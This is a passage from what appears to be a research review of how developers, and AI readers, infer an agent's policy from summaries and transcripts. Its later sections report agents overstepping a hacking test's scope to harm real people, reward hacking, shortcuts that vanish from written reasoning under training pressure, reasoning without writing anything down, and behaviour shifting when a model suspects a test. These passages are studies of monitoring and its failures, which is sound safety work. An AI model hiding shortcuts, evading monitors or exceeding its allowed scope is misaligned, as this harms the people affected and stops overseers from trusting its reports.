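Huang and colleagues tested this ability with critical states, in which the agent's choice of action matters greatly. Their first study used the video game Pong and had 72 participants in six groups. Five groups saw hand-made sets of critical states. One set was correct, one lacked an important state, two included states that weren't critical, and one showed the agent moving the wrong way. The sixth group learned only that the agent won 95% of its games. Everyone then said whether they would take control from the agent in each of six situations.

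People mainly took control in the two situations they considered critical. Showing them a wrong move made them trust the agent significantly less and, in some situations, take control significantly more often. Leaving out a critical state did not lower their stated trust, and there was only weak evidence that it made them take control more. Even among people who had seen a correct set, almost half took control in a situation the agent would have handled.

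The second study used two driving agents trained for different lengths of time. Of its 60 participants, a third saw each driver's critical states, a third saw random states and a third watched a one-minute recording. Only the people who saw critical states took control from the worse driver significantly more often than from the better one. They were also less likely than the other groups to take control from either driver. When asked directly about trust, they tended to favour the better driver, but most of the differences were not significant.

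Huang and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust. That is right in the sense that people distinguish between the drivers, but taking control less often is not always good. Suppose one group takes control from the better driver in 30% of dangerous situations and from the worse driver in 45%, while a second group takes control from both in 60%. The first group distinguishes between the drivers, but it leaves the worse one in charge in 55% of dangerous situations, compared with 40% for the second group. If missing a necessary takeover is much worse than making an unnecessary one, the second group may be safer.

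Studies of language-model agents have focused most on this ability. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the available checks. People readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and some saw such evidence but misread it.

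The pattern resembles the Pong result, in which seeing a wrong move made people wary but a missing state mostly did not. In interviews before the main study, one regular user of AI tools said they looked at little of an agent's work "unless it is not working". Another said they checked carefully at first but stopped once the agent seemed to be doing a good job. A summary full of successes could also lead people to check less.

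Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 people, of how people check the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first, participants ran the agent themselves with its ordinary display of steps and summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong result. In the second, participants judged finished answers using three experimental displays. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a display organised around what the task required.

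The third study tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster by 0.65 standard deviations (Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples), but their accuracy improved by only 0.18. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy, but it gives no good reason to expect a large one. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

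Even someone who knows that an agent has failed may not know how to help it. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that lets a developer return to an earlier message in a run, edit it and resume the run from there. Eight participants each received a failed run, a list of its errors and 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer, and two succeeded. More than half of the 24 edits made an instruction more specific, for example by telling an agent to sort a table before reading it. The study had no comparison group, so how much the tool helped is unknown.

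These studies support part of the earlier findings, that people react to visible mistakes and overlook problems that nothing on the screen indicates. But participants in these studies were checking the run in front of them, whereas Huang and colleagues asked whether seeing an agent's past behaviour prepares a person to supervise it later. No experiment found so far has tested this with language-model agents.

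For a fair test, researchers should also avoid telling people what to look for. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised an agent on eight others, on web pages with designs meant to manipulate users. They weren't told the study was about these designs. In a similar experiment, researchers could give some supervisors chosen excerpts from the agent's past runs and others random ones, then compare how often each group intervenes when it should and when it shouldn't.

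### Finding the fault in a recorded run

Most tools for reading transcripts are designed to support a fifth ability, explaining what went wrong in one run. Someone can do this well without knowing whether the agent usually makes that mistake.

*DiLLS* (2026) describes a three-layer display. The top layer shows the plans that a group of agents made and which actions they completed or failed, the middle layer shows the operations within each action, and the bottom layer shows the original log. Twelve developers had 20 minutes to diagnose one failed run using the display and 20 minutes to diagnose another using the raw log. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with the display and 2.25 with the log.

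Nobody had established which failures were real, so more reports do not necessarily mean a better diagnosis. All three people who examined a case agreed on 58% of its failures when they used the display, compared with 20% when they used the log. That is encouraging, but the display marks failed actions and stalled progress the same way for everyone, so people might agree because they followed the same marks. The marks can also be wrong. One participant noticed that the agents had counted a repeated search as progress although it had found nothing new.

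In a similar small test of AGDebugger, six people each examined one failed run with the full tool and another with a version that let them read the log but not rerun anything. They described the errors equally well with both versions. However, they had only 15 minutes per run and read for about 10 before trying an edit, so they had little time to benefit from the tool's main feature.

Small samples are a general problem in these experiments because they can miss quite large effects. Huber and colleagues found that people chose correctly between Pac-Man players 54% of the time with one display and 70% with another. An experiment needs about 140 independent answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Twelve developers can supply that many only if each answers about a dozen questions per display, and answers from the same person are not fully independent. The samples may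 be small because developers' time costs more than that of online participants.

The participants in both studies also knew that their runs had failed. A developer with a collection of unmarked transcripts first has to suspect that something is wrong, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had the most trouble with that step.

### Liking a summary and feeling sure

People's confidence often doesn't match their accuracy. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, people compared the middle and strongest players much more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but felt no more confident. In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS again improved accuracy over random clips but not confidence. People were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with plain HIGHLIGHTS on both the hardest and easiest comparisons, but more accurate only on the hardest. Amir and Amir suggest that people may feel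 satisfied with a short summary because they don't know what it leaves out.

Ratings of a summary are also an unreliable guide to how well people understand the agent. People gave much better answers with Septon and colleagues' bar charts than with video clips, but they were not more satisfied with the charts. Five of the six people in the first AGDebugger study preferred the full tool, although it had not improved their descriptions of the errors. Most participants in the SySLLM experiment preferred the written summaries, but these did not help them recognise an agent any better.

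People can also prefer the summaries that help them answer more accurately. In Huber and colleagues' study, participants were more satisfied and better at identifying what the Pac-Man agents prioritized when they saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Even so, high ratings can't replace a test with right answers.

False confidence does the most harm when it stops people from checking. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, people who missed an error were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent's answer with the new display than with the old one. Suppose a developer misses four errors in ten with either display, but with the old one she feels unsure about three of the four and checks them again. With the new display she feels sure about all four and rechecks none, so more errors reach her users.

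Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were also often confident while missing defects. This finding has the best evidence of transfer of any about people, since it appears in both games and real software tools, and among both lay people and experienced users. It also complicates the results for *DiLLS*, where developers rated their confidence at 4.50 out of 5 with the layered display and 3.42 with the raw log. Without an answer key, nobody can tell whether the extra confidence was justified.

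### When the reader is an AI

Another AI system may also use a summary to decide whether an agent is fit for a job or needs closer monitoring. Like a human reader, it has to generalise from what the summary shows, although it doesn't get bored.

Lage and colleagues' simulated readers were simple programs that depended on a suitable summary much more than people did. On the questions the participants answered, the programs predicted 67% to 100% of actions correctly with a summary made for their own way of generalising, and 11% to 33% with the other kind. In the tile world, people did better than the programs with unsuitable summaries, perhaps because a person can switch approach when one isn't working.

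Some summaries suit more than one kind of reader. In the simulations in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019), some summaries in Pac-Man and the medical task worked well for both imitators and readers who infer goals, but no summary of the tile world did. One Pac-Man summary, made up of two-step trajectories for a reader who infers goals, also worked better for an imitator than summaries with longer trajectories.

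Nobody can write down in advance how a language model will generalise from a summary. But a developer doesn't need a formula for M if she can run the reader itself:

1. Set aside some of the agent's runs and write several candidate summaries of the others.
2. Give each summary to the reading model, and ask it to predict the agent's choices at selected points in the runs set aside.
3. Ask it the same questions without any summary.
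4. Keep the summary that improves its predictions most, and check the improvement on a further set of runs.

The third step matters because a language model has already learned a good deal about how coding agents behave. If it predicts 75% of choices correctly without a summary and 80% with one, the summary added only five percentage points. A reader built on the same model as the agent might do well by predicting what it would do itself, but could then fail when the agent's instructions or tools change.

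This test is easy to repeat for many summaries, which is hardly possible with human participants. It can't show which summary would help a developer, though, because she may generalise differently. A model can read hundreds of excerpts, so the limit k depends on the cost of processing them and on how much text the model can use reliably.

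## What a transcript leaves out about the agent's policy

Suppose a developer reads 200 transcripts of a coding agent, and in every one the agent asks permission before it deletes a file. She concludes that the agent asks before deleting files. The transcripts cover 200 past runs, but her conclusion is about the agent's policy, so she relies on four premises:

1. The runs resemble the ones she cares about.
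2. The record is complete.
3. The written reasoning reflects what drove the agent's actions.
4. The agent would act the same way if it did not suspect a test.

An analyst who only wants to know what the agent does can drop the premise about reasoning. She needs it to explain why the agent asks, or to use a scanner that looks for bad intentions in what the agent writes. A summary of a Pac-Man player rests on much the same premises, but most are easier to defend in that case.

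### Runs under one set of conditions

Two hundred runs without an exception are fairly strong evidence, but only about runs drawn in the same way as the ones she read.

Researchers who summarise small agents can usually meet that condition, because they can run the agent in a simulator as often as they like. Participants in Amir and Amir's study watched clips of the agent playing a game, then imagined it playing the same game on their behalf. The researchers could have simulated more games if a situation came up too rarely.

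Transcripts come from particular tasks, prompts and tools, and developers often get them from someone else's test. Changing one setting can change the agent's habits. For example, a higher reasoning effort made Claude Opus 4.8 review its own work far more often. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises a study in which raising the usual limits on computing power changed how capable agents appeared and how difficult a task they could solve. The model tested may also differ from the one in use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because the incidents arose much earlier in development.

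Even with the conditions fixed, one run does not reliably predict the next. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers 43 runs in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted a hacking challenge. In nine of them, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Five transcripts chosen at random would have had a 29% chance of including none of those nine, and someone who read only the worst transcript might have thought that the model always behaved that way.

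The rate of 9 in 43 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. It comes from a model that had internet access and lacked the safeguards Anthropic adds to its general-release models, so it is not an estimate of how often customers would see such behaviour.

### Gaps in the record

In a Markov decision process, the state contains everything that the policy can respond to. A log of every state and action in a Pac-Man game therefore includes everything that could have affected the player's choices, apart from chance.

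A language model responds to all the text in its context, but a log may omit some of that text, such as the standing instructions, or replace the reasoning with a summary, which adds the summariser's errors. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the same incident for the UK AI Security Institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, with access to the models' full reasoning. Under an agreement with Anthropic, only a small number of researchers at the two organisations could analyse the unredacted transcripts.

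A review of transcripts can also miss whole runs. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three earlier incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

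The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A filter looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is much better evidence than the first scan, but the search would have missed any incident in a transcript that the filter did not flag.

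### Reasoning that training can reshape

A value-based agent takes the move with the highest action value, and HIGHLIGHTS uses these same values to select the states it shows. Summaries of small agents can also mislead, because a poorly trained agent's values are a poor guide to which states matter, but even wrong values determine the agent's moves.

The reasoning in a transcript, which the model writes before it acts, has a looser connection to the action, though it often helps explain it. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, describes a model that was asked to fix a code repository. Its written reasoning revealed that it was reward hacking, or earning its reward through a shortcut that its developers did not intend. But training also affects this text, and a penalty can change what a model writes without changing what it does.

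In October 2026, Google described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

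The full account is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In the passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes from it, Google adds that features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate, 100 shortcuts at the start of training would correspond to these figures:

| | Start of training | End of training |
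|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A scanner that read only the reasoning would report about 10% fewer shortcuts, although the actual number rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

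The run was not part of any production model, so these figures don't show how often Gemini 4 Argon takes shortcuts silently. Avoiding this penalty may not be enough to prevent silent shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar result with a KL penalty, which is commonly used in training to keep a model close to its starting version. The model learned to cheat while its reasoning described solving the problem properly.

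Newer models can also reason more without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Much of what decides a coding agent's next command could therefore be missing from its written reasoning, even if nothing in training discouraged the agent from including it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from many AI companies and institutes, had already accepted that monitoring a model's reasoning would miss some misbehaviour, but still considered it worthwhile.

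### Knowing one thing and doing another

Reasoning can be accurate and still fail to predict the action. Okcu and colleagues measured this in their grid world. They estimated what the model believed about its situation from its internal activity, and what it valued from its past choices. The belief–action gap is the value it gave up by not taking the best action according to its own beliefs:

gap = maxₐ E[value of a] − E[value of the action taken]

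where E is the average over the situations that the model considers possible. Suppose the model's internal activity implies a 90% chance that the door is open. Going to the door is worth 10 if it is open and 0 if it is closed, and another route is worth 4 either way. The door is then worth 9 on average, so a model that takes the other route has a gap of 5.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to choose immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning evidently helped, but the model still gave up some value. Part of the remaining gap may come from the measurement, since the inferred values predicted the model's moves poorly. In three simpler cases, which don't depend on those values, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved into the wall anyway.

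The model's reasoning affected its choice of move, which changed when Okcu and colleagues replaced the reasoning with text from another decision. But in 753 decisions where the researchers could locate the sentence announcing a move, the preferred move had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens, so a reader who treats that sentence as the moment of decision will usually look too late in the text.

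Järviniemi and colleagues found a more serious gap. They returned models to a point in the hacking test just before a harmful action against someone outside the test, and simulated all the tools. They edited the summary of earlier work to add evidence that this person was real and unconnected to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. Six of the seven models often took the harmful action in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people.

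The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found a clear gap in three models. With either question, asking an agent what it thinks of an action is a poor substitute for observing what it does. Reading the reasoning would not have solved the problem, because the models considered possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they went ahead, depending on the model. A scanner that looked for such reasoning would have missed the rest.

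### Suspicion of a test

The early Pac-Man agents saw the game through seven features, none of which indicated whether anyone was recording, so they could not behave differently when recorded. A language model can pick up hints of recording from its instructions, its files or an implausible task, and its behavior could change in response.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The technical report behind that account, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening.

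The 96% figure means these runs contain almost no examples of the model acting without that suspicion. Among 500 such runs, about 20 would lack it. Those 20 might also differ in other ways, such as having easier tasks, so comparing them with the other 480 would not show how the suspicion affects the model's behavior.

The figure does not mean that the model concluded it was in a test, changed its behaviour, or would behave worse in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models also mention being in a simulation during real use. If an agent is equally suspicious in both settings, its behaviour in tests might still be a good guide to its behaviour in real use.

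Measuring how a model's beliefs affect its behaviour requires changing what it has reason to believe. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single environment.

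Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. An agent that thinks a test measures persistence, for instance, might ignore a warning that it would otherwise obey.

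These two results may be compatible. In the added line, peralice announced a test and also mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, and Fable 5.2 may have responded to that hint about the objective. The models and tasks also differed.

A model that wrongly suspects it is in a simulation can do harm. In the July incident, Mythos 5 said that the real people it was targeting were simulated, and kept targeting them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

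### Evidence apart from the reasoning

A developer can check actions and tool results without trusting the reasoning. Google could count silent shortcuts because they left traces in the solutions. peralice at first thought the graders were wrong to mark some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, because the model's account sounded honest, but the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described. For the question about deleted files, the developer can list every deletion and check whether the agent asked for permission first. Actions are weaker evidence about motives, since a deletion can be a mistake, a misunderstanding or a deliberate shortcut.

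She can also repeat runs under changed conditions instead of only resampling from the same point. If she suspects that the agent asks permission only because the task looks like a test, she can make the task more realistic and count again how often it asks. This works only if the agent finds the new version convincing. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their resumed runs because it was so aware of the simulation that they could not be confident in the results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using several sources of evidence, each with its own shortcomings, including fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits.

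A model's internal activity provides evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the network's activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connected the model's suspicion that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made. The findings reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the suspicion made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

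An agent may not use every fact that researchers can read from its network. Okcu and colleagues could tell from the grid-world model's activity, before it began to reason, whether it held the key, with 100% accuracy in states they had set aside for testing. But editing the activity during its reasoning gave them only limited control over its next move. This kind of evidence also requires access to the network, which a developer who rents a model from another company usually doesn't have.
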